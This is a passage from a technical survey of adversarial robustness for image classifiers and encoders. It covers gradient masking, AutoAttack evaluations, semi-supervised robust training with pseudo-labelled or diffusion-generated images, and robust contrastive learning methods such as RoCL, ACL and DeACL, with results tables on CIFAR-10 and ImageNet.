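A test with a small budget also leaves larger changes unexamined. Tramèr and colleagues found that an MNIST model adversarially trained with a budget of 0.2 gained almost no ordinary robustness at 0.3, yet at 0.3 and above it was more likely than an undefended model to miss a real change of digit. A test at 0.2 would have shown only the benefit of the training.

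### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

Gradient masking can make attacks fail with or without labels. One cause is the scale of the logits. Suppose the top two logits of a classifier differ by 2. Multiplying all its logits by 100 doesn't change its predictions, but the difference becomes 200 and the second class's probability falls to about $10^{-87}$, which a computer normally rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then vanishes, and PGD has no direction to follow.

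*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* found that the gradient of a published CIFAR-10 defence was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD effective again.

The same paper's AutoAttack combines four attacks that fail for different reasons:

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** starts with large steps, halves the step size when progress stalls, and continues from the best point found so far.
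- **Auto-PGD with a ratio loss** aims at nine wrong classes in turn. The untargeted form of this loss is $-(z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i)/(z_{(1)} - z_{(3)})$, where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves it unchanged.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, also with nine target classes.
- **Square Attack** tries random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

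Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. For the defence with the vanishing gradient, accuracy was 79.7% under the cross-entropy attack alone and 40.2% under all four. For 48 of the 49 models without random components, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 of them the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

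AutoAttack uses the true label, but a tester without labels can use the model's predicted label instead. The attack is just as strong on images that the model classifies correctly, so a lack of labels is no reason to measure stability with plain PGD, which is weaker.

### Feature scattering

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, wanted to avoid label leaking, so they computed their training attack without labels. It compares a whole batch of clean images $x_i$ with a batch of altered ones $x'_j$:

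$$D = \min_T \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,\big(1 - \cos(f(x_i), f(x'_j))\big)$$

Here $f$ is the network up to its softmax layer, and $T_{ij}$ is how much of clean image $i$ the method matches to altered image $j$. $D$ is the smallest total feature distance over all complete matchings, known as an optimal transport distance. The attack takes one step from a random start to increase $D$. Swapping the features of two images would leave $D$ at zero, because the matching could swap them back, so the attack has to move the batch as a whole away from the clean features.

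Although the attack uses no labels, the network then trains on the altered images with their true labels. Label smoothing softens these labels by moving part of the target probability from the correct class to the others.

The table compares the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with standard adversarial training. The last column comes from the AutoAttack paper, which tested a different copy of the standard model.

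| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Margin loss, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (PGD) | 85.7% | 44.9% | 44.8% | 45.4% | 44.0% |
| Feature scattering | 90.0% | 70.5% | 68.6% | 60.6% | 36.6% |

The margin loss is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. Feature scattering seemed far more robust than standard training under the original tests, but it was less robust under AutoAttack. Of AutoAttack's four attacks, the cross-entropy attack alone reduced accuracy to 64.4%, while the attack that used the ratio loss and aimed at chosen classes reduced it to 37.3%.

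Zhang and Wang had used transferred attacks to check for this kind of problem, and accuracy stayed at about 80% or more. But a failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness, for the reasons given in the previous section.

### What label smoothing does to an attack

The smoothed labels are probably part of the explanation. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network on clean images only, with smoothing so heavy that the target was 19% for the correct class and 9% for each of the others. The network still scored better under PGD than one trained with standard adversarial training.

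| Attack | Accuracy of the smoothed network |
|---|---|
| None | 94.7% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.0% |
| PGD, 20 smaller steps | 74.8% |
| PGD computed on an ordinary network | 8.2% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 6.9% |
| PGD from 20 varied starting points (ODI) | 0.15% |

The network had almost no defence against attacks. A careful tester would have suspected this from two of the results, even without the strongest attacks. Accuracy rose when the attack took more steps, and an attack computed on another network lowered accuracy far more than one computed on the network itself.

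*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation. An attack on the margin loss changes the image to lower the correct class's logit and raise the highest wrong logit. If these two goals require opposite changes, the attack follows the larger gradient, even when that doesn't lead to a misclassification. Suppose that moving right lowers the correct logit quickly at first and the wrong logit slowly. The attack moves right, where the correct logit may remain higher, although moving left might have raised the wrong logit above it. Smoothing trains the network to score all wrong classes alike, which weakens the gradient of the wrong logit.

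On four defences, including feature scattering, they found that PGD worked better when it only raised the strongest rival logit and left the correct logit out of the loss. Their own attack starts with one term of the margin loss at a time, then switches to the full loss. When they added only smoothing to standard adversarial training, accuracy rose from 45.3% to 51.2% under PGD but changed only from 44.7% to 44.5% under their attack. Fu and colleagues doubt that imbalanced gradients are the whole explanation, but agree that the robustness isn't real.

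### Were the missing labels to blame?

Zhang and Wang tested feature scattering with attacks that used the true labels, so its inflated score didn't come from a test without labels. Training with a label-free attack doesn't reliably inflate scores either, as other CIFAR-10 defences in the AutoAttack study show.

| Defence | Does the training attack use the true label? | Reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
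| Feature scattering | No | 60.6% | 36.6% |
| TRADES | No | 56.4% | 53.1% |
| Sensible adversarial training | Yes | 57.2% | 34.2% |
| Bilateral training, two models | Yes | 58.6% and 66.9% | 29.4% and 26.9% |
| Standard adversarial training | Yes | 47.0% | 44.0% |

TRADES, which chooses its perturbations by KL divergence, lost only about three points. Sensible adversarial training, which stops each attack once the loss on the true label passes a threshold, lost 23. Bilateral training, which targets classes other than the true one and also changes the labels, lost even more. Ma and colleagues attribute the large drops to smoothing or to training rules with a similar effect. The false claim therefore came from the weak test.

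It is harder to tell whether the label-free attack also reduced feature scattering's real robustness. Its 36.6% accuracy under AutoAttack is below the 44.0% of standard training, but it also used a single attack step and smoothed labels. Zhang and Wang compared training attacks under otherwise equal settings. Under the 100-step margin attack, the network trained with feature scattering had 60.6% accuracy, against 50.3% for one trained with a label-dependent attack and 26.2% for one trained with random noise. However, all three used label smoothing, and AutoAttack later showed that the first figure was 24 points too high. The other two may also be inflated, by different amounts, so the comparison can't show whether the label-free attack reduced robustness.

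## Does adversarial training of a classifier need labelled data?

A robust classifier has to classify the unaltered image correctly and give the same answer for every alteration within the budget. Learning the correct answers requires labels for at least some images, but any image, labelled or not, can be used to teach the classifier to keep its answer.

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, start from an inequality that rearranges the lower bound on robust accuracy in the previous section:

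$$\text{robust error} \;\le\; \text{clean error} + \text{share of predictions an attack can change}$$

Only the clean error depends on labels, and it is usually the smaller part of robust error. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was right on 87% of clean test images and 46% of attacked ones. Of its 54% robust error, 13 points were mistakes on clean images and 41 points came from predictions that the attack changed. The network resisted almost every attack on its training images, so its predictions were stable near those images but not near new ones. Training on more images, possibly without labels, might fix that.

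### Which term uses the label?

Virtual adversarial training separates the two jobs in its loss. With $n$ labelled images among $N$ images in total, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} L(\theta, x, y) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\hat p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the virtual adversarial direction derived earlier, and $\hat p(x)$ is the model's output on the clean image. The update treats $\hat p(x)$ as a constant. Only the first sum uses labels. Miyato and colleagues designed the method to improve ordinary accuracy when labels are scarce, so a rough perturbation was enough.

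TRADES, a 2019 method for robust training, has almost the same form but uses a stronger attack:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

PGD approximates the maximum, and $\beta$ sets how much clean accuracy the trainer gives up for stability. TRADES was introduced for fully labelled datasets, but its second term doesn't use the label $y$, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images.

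### Training with 4,000 labels

Uesato and colleagues tried two ways of adding unlabelled images to adversarial training. In the online-target version, the current model's output on the clean image is the target for the altered one, as in TRADES. In the fixed-target version, an ordinary classifier trained on the labelled images assigns a pseudo-label to each unlabelled one, and adversarial training then uses these pseudo-labels as if they were true labels. Combining the two losses gave the best results.

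The online version needed two precautions. The attack pushed the image away from the predicted label instead of maximising the KL divergence, to avoid the zero gradient and the unlucky random starts described earlier. The target also had to stay constant during each update. When it changed, the network learned to assign equal probability to all classes for every unlabelled image, which made its predictions stable but useless for classification.

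For CIFAR-10, they set aside 10,000 of the 50,000 training images for validation, kept the labels of 4,000, and used another 32,000 without labels. For SVHN, they used 1,000 labelled and 60,000 unlabelled images. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for SVHN. The table gives robust accuracy under a 20-step attack.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 32.5% | 66.0% |
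| Plus unlabelled, virtual adversarial training | about 39% | about 81% |
| Plus unlabelled, online targets | about 45% | about 83% |
| Plus unlabelled, both kinds of target | 54.1% | 84.4% |
| The same images, all labelled | 55.5% | 86.2% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the differences Uesato and colleagues report. Fixed targets alone clearly beat online targets on CIFAR-10 and did about as well on SVHN. For virtual adversarial training, the researchers replaced power iteration with a single FGSM step to suit a per-pixel budget, so its weaker result mainly shows that a one-step attack isn't enough.

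On CIFAR-10, the extra images brought 94% as much improvement without labels as with them, and on SVHN 91%. Uesato and colleagues report shares above 97%, but these seem to be ratios of the accuracies, not of the improvements. The gap widened with fewer labels, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 51.9% with 2,000 labels to 47.7% with 1,000.

### Why robustness needs more data, and why labels need not come with it

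Both this study and Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, explain the result with a model that Schmidt and colleagues had proposed in 2018. There are two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and each input has $d$ coordinates:

$$x = y\mu + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{noise} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

A simple learner averages $y_i x_i$ over the training examples to get a weight vector $w$, and classifies a new input by the sign of $w \cdot x$. If $\mu$ is 1 in every coordinate, each weight is 1 plus an error of typical size $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ examples.

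In ordinary classification, these errors in the weights largely cancel, because they are positive in some coordinates and negative in others. An attacker prevents this by moving each coordinate of the input by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by $\varepsilon\sum_j |w_j|$, so every error in the weights adds to the drop, whatever its sign.

Suppose there are a million coordinates, $\sigma^2 = 1000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.4$. The signal adds about 1 per coordinate to the score of a positive input. After one example, the average size of a weight is about 25, so the attack subtracts about 10 per coordinate. After 200 examples, the average size is about 2 and the attack subtracts 0.78, less than the signal adds.

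Now suppose the learner has one labelled example and many unlabelled ones. The classifier built from the single example is right 84% of the time, so it can supply pseudo-labels. If a share $e$ of the pseudo-labels is wrong, the average becomes

$$w \approx (1-2e)\,\mu + \text{noise of size } \sigma/\sqrt{m}$$

where $m$ is the number of unlabelled examples. Wrong pseudo-labels shrink the signal but barely change its direction. To make up for the smaller signal, the learner needs $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many examples, which is about 2.1 times as many when 16% are wrong.

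| Training data | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 labelled example | 84% | 0% |
| 100 labelled | almost 100% | 29% |
| 200 labelled | almost 100% | 99.7% |
| 1 labelled and 430 unlabelled | almost 100% | 99.7% |

Carmon and colleagues prove the general version. They set $\|\mu\|^2 = d$ and $\sigma^2 = \sqrt{n_0 d}$, so that about $n_0$ labelled examples are enough for an ordinary error of at most a third. A robust error of at most 0.1% then takes

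$$4\,n_0\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

labelled examples, or $n_0$ labelled ones and 72 times this number of unlabelled ones. The factor of 72 allows for a very poor first classifier. The extra demand isn't a weakness of averaging, because Schmidt and colleagues had proved that every learning method needs nearly as many examples, up to a factor that grows with $\log d$. Uesato and colleagues prove a similar theorem in which a single label is enough.

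The argument needs a first classifier that does better than chance. At $e = 1/2$ the signal disappears, and no number of unlabelled examples can recover it. The argument also relies on the wrongly labelled examples not all pulling the average in some other meaningful direction. This holds in the model, but real mistakes may pull the average that way, for instance if a classifier labels most deer as horses.

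### Robust self-training

Carmon and colleagues turned the proof into a method called robust self-training. They train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, use it to pseudo-label the unlabelled ones, and then train a new network on all the images with the TRADES loss. The first classifier doesn't have to be robust, because it is only used on unaltered images.

They added 500,000 web images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled ones. The table gives accuracy at 8/255 under the strongest attack tried on each model.

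| Training | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, labelled images only | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Adversarial pre-training on labelled ImageNet images | 87.1% | 57.4% |
| 500,000 unlabelled images, online targets | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| 500,000 unlabelled images, pseudo-labels, no adversarial training | 96.4% | 0% |
| Robust self-training | 89.7% | 62.5% |

Robust self-training raised both clean and robust accuracy. The gains seem to come from the extra images, since Carmon and colleagues' own network reached at most 54.1% without them. That network also overfitted, with its robust accuracy falling late in training, which didn't happen with the extra images. Two strong kinds of data augmentation, which make new training images by cutting out or distorting parts of old ones, didn't make up for the lack of extra images, as the better one reached 51.2%.

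Online targets helped much less, as they had for Uesato and colleagues on CIFAR-10. Carmon and colleagues suggest that accurate pseudo-labels give a direct training signal from the start, whereas a robust network is never accurate enough on clean images for its own predictions to be good targets. Virtual adversarial training is often combined with a penalty on uncertain outputs, but the penalty reduced robust accuracy. In a smaller network, accuracy fell from 53.6% without the penalty to 15.4% with a heavy one.

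SVHN's 531,000 extra images are labelled, so the trainer can hide the labels to test directly how much they add. At a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% when they had pseudo-labels and 86.4% when they had their true labels.

Carmon and colleagues also trained networks to be stable under random noise, which allows a certificate for a smoothed version of the classifier. On CIFAR-10, unlabelled images raised certified accuracy at 2/255 from 58.6% to 63.8%. Gradient masking can't have inflated this figure, because computing it involves no attack.

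### How carefully must someone choose the images?

Unlabelled images from the web often show none of the classifier's classes. Both groups took theirs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered by searching the web for each of about 75,000 words. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of that collection.

Uesato and colleagues kept web images whose search words matched a CIFAR-10 class, removed near-copies of test images, and ranked the rest by a classifier's confidence. Training on 4,000 labelled images and 32,000 of these web images gave a robust accuracy of 48.6%. This was 5.5 points lower than with CIFAR-10's own images in place of the web images, but 16 points higher than with the labelled images alone.

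They then used all of CIFAR-10's training labels and larger sets of web images. The last column shows accuracy under MultiTargeted, a much stronger attack that targets each wrong class in turn, with 20 random starts per class.

| Network depth | Web images | Clean | 20-step attack | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 (TRADES) | None | 84.9% | 57.1% | 52.6% |
| 34 | 100,000 | 86.0% | 59.4% | 52.6% |
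| 34 | 200,000 | 85.9% | 62.2% | 53.4% |
| 34 | 500,000 | 78.3% | 58.0% | 49.0% |
| 106 | 200,000 | 86.5% | 63.7% | 56.3% |

With the network depth held at 34, the best gain was five points under the 20-step attack but less than one point under the stronger attack. Most of the improvement behind the record 56.3% came with the deeper network, and Uesato and colleagues didn't train an equally deep network without the web images. The experiments with 4,000 labels used only the 20-step attack, so they may also somewhat overstate the gains.

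The largest set did harm, which Uesato and colleagues blame on images that belonged to none of the classes. They started with about a million candidates for dogs but only about 50,000 for deer or frogs, so they had to accept doubtful images and repeat some. Carmon and colleagues used just as many images but gained seven points. They ignored the search words and trained a classifier with an eleventh class for "none of these". The studies differ in other ways too, but the number of images clearly wasn't the only problem.

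Carmon and colleagues also mixed in random images on purpose. Robust accuracy still improved noticeably when only half the images were relevant, and adding only irrelevant ones neither helped nor hurt adversarial training. Training with random noise was more sensitive to irrelevant images, and did worse than with no extra data when 20% or fewer were relevant. In the two-Gaussian model, if only a share $\alpha$ of the images is relevant, the total number needed grows by a factor of $1/\alpha^2$.

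Choosing these web images depended on labelled data, because in both studies the classifier that selected them had learned from CIFAR-10's labels. This matters most for the experiments with few labels. Carmon and colleagues found that training with 8,000 labels and the web images beat training with all 50,000 labels and no web images, but the selection had already used all 50,000.

### From web images to generated ones

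Researchers now often generate the extra images instead of searching for them, using diffusion models, which learn to make images by removing noise. A diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's training set can produce as many new images as the researcher wants. If the researcher specifies which class to generate, that class serves as the label. Otherwise a classifier assigns a pseudo-label. Nobody labels the new images by hand, but their labels still derive from those of the original dataset.

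*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) collects results that show how far this approach has progressed. All figures are for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255. WRN stands for Wide ResNet, a convolutional network, and ViT for vision transformer.

| Network | Generated images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
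| WRN-34-10 | None | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| ViT-B/2, with diffusion features | 50 million | 95.1% | 72.0% |

The rows also differ in network and length of training, so the images don't account for all of the difference in accuracy. The network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, which kept 73.7% accuracy under attack, was trained on 300 million generated images. In 2025, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reported 74.97% with a larger transformer, ViT-L/2. Training time mattered a lot, since the same network reached 72.2% after a fifth as many passes through the training data.

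Wu and colleagues also varied the share of generated images in the training mix. Under a 40-step PGD attack, ViT-B/2 kept 56.9% accuracy when trained only on real images, 73.8% with nine generated images per real one, and 73.6% with only generated images. Including real images in the classifier's training made little difference once the diffusion model had learned from them.

The last row of the table uses the diffusion model as a teacher too. Huang and colleagues add a term that pulls the classifier's features on an altered image towards the diffusion model's features on a slightly noisy copy of the original. As a check, they took the features from a network with the same architecture that had learned to classify noisy images. With a WRN-28-10 and a million generated images, robust accuracy was 64.1% with the diffusion features and 62.6% with the classifier's, which is below the 63.4% without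 any such term. Learning to remove noise seems to produce features that learning to name the class does not. (The diffusion features aren't label-free, since the model also receives the image's class.)

On ImageNet at 4/255, four million generated images raised a convolutional network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.4% to 54.3%, and the diffusion features raised it to 56.4%.

More images will not necessarily keep helping. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* fits the loss under attack as

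$$\frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

for a network with $N$ weights and $D$ training images. $B$ and $E$ both depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. A larger network and more images shrink the first two terms but leave $E$ alone. Even with perfect images, the fit predicts that accuracy levels off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations.

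### Does the network learn the wrong pseudo-labels too?

Adversarial training of a classifier does need labelled data, and clean accuracy falls when labels are scarce. Uesato and colleagues trained initial classifiers on between 500 and 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, which produced pseudo-labels with error rates from 48% down to 7%. In ordinary training on these pseudo-labels, each extra percentage point of label error lowered clean accuracy by 0.78 points.

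Robust accuracy was much less sensitive to label error. It hardly changed between 7% and 23% error, and at 48% it was still 6.3 points above the best result without unlabelled images. Random errors did even less damage, lowering robust accuracy by less than ten points when half the pseudo-labels were wrong.

Uesato and colleagues explain this by the two terms of the opening inequality. Training on an image of a deer with the pseudo-label "horse" pushes the network towards the wrong class, but it also trains the network to give the same answer for every perturbation within the budget. Lack of stability was the larger problem, so mislabelled images were still useful.

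The explanation also suggests that wrong pseudo-labels will start to matter when the network's robust accuracy approaches the clean accuracy of the classifier that produced them. A network that copied this classifier exactly, and never changed its answer under attack, would have a robust accuracy equal to the classifier's clean accuracy. If 80% of the pseudo-labels are right, a network with a robust accuracy of about 50% is far below this ceiling, but one with 75% is close to it. The ceiling isn't strict, since Carmon and colleagues found that with few labels the robust network was slightly more accurate on clean images than the classifier that had labelled its data.

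Errors in pseudo-labels matter least when the pseudo-labels are used only to build the attack. *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* (2025) adapts classifiers from labelled images of one kind to unlabelled images of another. Using true labels instead of pseudo-labels to build the training attacks made almost no difference to robustness. An attack has to push the image towards some other class, and it can usually do that even if the pseudo-label is slightly inaccurate.

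### True labels are not perfect targets either

Dong and colleagues, whose argument that a copied label can be partly wrong came up in the previous section, put a lower limit on the resulting noise. If $q$ is the average probability that a careful labeller would give the recorded label to a clean image, the share of wrong labels after the attack is at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L} - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M$$

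minus a sampling error. $L$ limits how fast the labellers' probabilities can change as the image changes, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are the smallest and largest curvatures of those probabilities. The first term gives the noise its dependence on the budget and on ambiguous images. At large budgets the second term wins and the limit drops below zero, so the formula then guarantees nothing.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* provides some direct evidence of such noise. It estimates from a small study with people that about 10% of the images AutoAttack produced against the paper's best network no longer fit their original labels.

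Dong and colleagues use the noise to explain robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack peaks and then falls as adversarial training continues. They also try to correct the labels by training one network adversarially in the usual way, then training a second on targets that mix the first network's prediction for the altered image with the recorded label. They use a validation set to choose the proportions and how much to soften the prediction. For CIFAR-10 they choose 80% prediction and 20% recorded label.

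| Dataset | Recorded labels: best | Recorded labels: end of training | Mixed targets: best | Mixed targets: end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.4% | 41.4% | 49.1% | 48.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.8% | 19.8% | 26.4% | 26.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.2% | 15.4% | 18.3% | 18.4% |

These are accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255. A target that was mostly a model's own prediction therefore worked better than the true label alone. However, the first network was trained on true labels, and validation also required them.

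## Can an encoder be trained to be robust with no labels at all?

An encoder only has to place similar images near each other and keep each image's representation close to where it was when the image is attacked. It doesn't have to name what an image shows, as a classifier does. Contrastive learning already teaches an encoder to ignore cropping and colour changes, so one might expect the encoder to resist small perturbations too.

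### Are ordinary self-supervised encoders already robust?

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compares seven self-supervised ResNet-50 encoders with a supervised one on ImageNet, all without adversarial training. Of its 34 attacks, 18 compute a new perturbation for each image and 16 use one universal perturbation. The paper lists PGD budgets of 0.25 and 1 without a unit, presumably out of 255.

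| Encoder | Clean | PGD, 0.25/255 | PGD, 1/255 | Average over 34 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.1% | 35.3% | 0.4% | 34.5% |
| MoCo v3 | 74.6% | 42.4% | 1.1% | 40.5% |
| BYOL | 74.6% | 39.6% | 0.7% | 38.9% |
| VICReg | 71.3% | 42.4% | 1.5% | 37.0% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% | 42.4% | 1.5% | 36.5% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 25.7% | 0.2% | 34.2% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 26.5% | 0.2% | 32.6% |
| SimCLR | 68.9% | 26.6% | 0.3% | 32.1% |

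Çağatan and colleagues conclude that self-supervised encoders are generally more robust than the supervised one on ImageNet. On average across the attacks, four of the seven self-supervised encoders scored above the supervised network, but DINO, SwAV and SimCLR scored slightly below it. Pulfer and colleagues also cite earlier work in which DINO was no more robust than a supervised model. The averages include both strong attacks and very weak ones, such as a single-pixel attack that left every encoder with at least 66% accuracy. Under PGD at 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget, no encoder kept more than 1.5% accuracy.

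The ranking also depends on how the developer adapts the encoder. On CIFAR-10, with linear probes and FGSM at the smaller budget, the supervised encoder was the most robust at 42.8% and SwAV the least at 19.4%. After ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, SwAV was the most robust at 79.9% and the supervised encoder the least at 62.3%. In segmentation on PascalVOC with frozen encoders, attacks reduced every encoder's score by 73% to 78%.

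Ordinary training gives almost no robustness at standard perturbation sizes, with or without labels, so robustness has to come from adversarial training. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) found in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* that PGD attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy to 0.6% for an ordinary SimCLR encoder and 0.0% for an ordinary supervised network.

### RoCL: matching the attacked view to the clean ones

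Kim and colleagues moved adversarial training into contrastive learning with a method called RoCL (robust contrastive learning). Each training step has three parts:

1. Make two random views of each image, $v$ and $v'$, as in SimCLR.
2. Run the attack on the contrastive loss, described earlier, on $v$. The result, $v_{\text{adv}}$, is a view that the encoder tends to confuse with another image.
3. Update the weights to pull $v$, $v'$ and $v_{\text{adv}}$ together and push them away from the other images.

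Write $\ell(u; P, N)$ for the SimCLR loss of a view $u$ with negatives $N$, where a sum over a set of positives $P$ replaces the single positive. RoCL minimises

$$\ell\big(v; \{v', v_{\text{adv}}\}, N\big) + \lambda\,\ell\big(v_{\text{adv}}; \{v'\}, N\big)$$

Most of the training signal for correcting the attacked view comes from the second term, because one close positive is enough to make the first term small. Suppose $\tau = 0.5$ and there is a single negative. If the clean view $v$ has a similarity of 0.9 with $v'$, 0.1 with $v_{\text{adv}}$ and 0 with the negative, the first term is 0.13. Raising the similarity between $v$ and $v_{\text{adv}}$ to 0.9 would lower the first term only to 0.08. If the attacked view has a similarity of 0.1 with $v'$ and 0.6 with the negative, the second term is 1.31, and it falls to 0.15 when those similarities become 0.9 and 0.

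Kim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 this way on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, then added an ordinary linear probe. The model classified 83.7% of clean images correctly and 40.3% under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 81.6% and 44.5% for supervised adversarial training. Increasing the attack to 100 steps lowered RoCL's robust accuracy only to 39.7%, which suggests that the 20-step attack had not greatly overstated its robustness.

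RoCL scores at least 11 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. Two later papers both report 39.5% under PGD, but one gives 28.4% under AutoAttack and the other 23.4%. Their other CIFAR-10 figures for RoCL are identical, so one of the AutoAttack figures is probably a misprint.

### ACL: separate statistics for clean and attacked images

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, developed a similar method, ACL, at about the same time. ACL attacks both views and adds two contrastive losses, one for the clean pair and one for the attacked pair:

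$$\ell_{\text{clean}}(v, v') + \ell_{\text{attacked}}(v+\delta,\, v'+\delta')$$

The two losses share all the network's weights except those in the batch normalisation layers. These layers rescale the numbers inside the network using averages over the batch, which differ greatly between clean and attacked images. ACL therefore keeps one set of normalisation parameters for clean images and another for attacked ones. Robust accuracy after fine-tuning was 52.8% with two sets and 40.1% with a single shared set.

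After training, the user has to pick one set of batch-normalization layers. Both sets use the same convolutional weights, but the choice determines whether the encoder is robust. With the clean set and an ordinary probe, ACL scored 91.0% on clean images and 0.2% under PGD. With the attacked set, it scored 79.8% and 30.3%.

### Contrastive learning and adversarial training want different images

Contrastive learning works best when the images are heavily distorted, because an encoder learns little about dogs from matching two crops of a dog that already look alike. Adversarial training, however, works best on images similar to the test images. Later methods differ mainly in how they handle this conflict.

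Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, point out that attackers alter whole images, whereas RoCL and ACL train on attacked crops. Their method, AdvCL, attacks the untransformed image and adds it as a third view beside the two clean crops. This change accounted for most of the improvement in accuracy under PGD, which was 43.5% with attacked and clean crops and 50.2% with the attacked whole image and clean crops. A fourth view, containing only the image's fine detail, raised it to 50.5%.

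AdvCL also trains the encoder on clusters of images, to help it tell classes apart and not just individual images. An encoder already trained on ImageNet with SimCLR sorts the CIFAR-10 images into clusters, and AdvCL adversarially trains the new encoder to predict each image's cluster. This step raised the new encoder's accuracy from 77.7% to 80.9% on clean images and from 48.9% to 50.5% under PGD.

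Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, found that the distortions used in contrastive learning put the training images, by their measure, six times as far from the test images as the mild distortions used in supervised adversarial training. Heavy cropping can also turn images of different classes into the same plain black or white square, so no encoder can tell them apart. Training with distortions of a fixed medium strength gave 41.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, below the 46.2% they report for supervised training.

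DynACL starts with heavy image distortion and weakens it in stages until only horizontal flips remain. A second version, DynACL++, then clusters the embeddings and adversarially trains the network using the cluster numbers as labels. DynACL++ reached 46.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 37.6% for ACL in the paper's tests.

### The two-stage method

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*, avoid the conflict by training two encoders in turn. Their method is called DeACL. In the first stage, SimCLR trains an ordinary encoder $f_1$ with heavy distortion and no attacks. In the second, $f_1$ stays frozen and its embeddings serve as targets for a new encoder $f_2$, which trains on mildly distorted images. Apart from constants, the second-stage loss is

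$$\big[1-\cos(f_2(x), f_1(x))\big] + 2\,\big[1-\cos(f_2(x_{\text{adv}}), f_2(x))\big]$$

The attack moves $f_2(x_{\text{adv}})$ away from the target $f_1(x)$. The first term of the loss makes the embeddings useful and the second keeps them stable, as in TRADES, but with a vector in place of the label. The fixed targets serve the same purpose as the pseudo-labels in robust self-training.

The second stage needs no negatives, because an encoder that maps every image to one point would satisfy the second term perfectly but fail the first, whose targets differ from image to image. Adding a contrastive term lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.3% to 34.2%. Using heavy distortion in the second stage lowered it to 6.9%.

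Separating self-supervised learning from adversarial training also saves computation. Zhang and colleagues estimate that self-supervised learning needs perhaps ten times as many passes through the data as supervised learning, and that PGD makes each pass about seven times slower. Doing both at once therefore multiplies the computation by 70, while doing one after the other multiplies it by about 17.

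The table compares the encoders on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18, an ordinary linear probe and a budget of 8/255. The supervised encoder is an adversarially trained classifier whose last layer Fan and colleagues replaced with a linear probe. Training times come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Encoder | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 79.8% | 44.4% | 42.2% | – |
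| RoCL | 79.9% | 39.5% | 23.4% or 28.4% | 3.18 |
| ACL | 77.9% | 42.9% | 39.1% | 2.65 |
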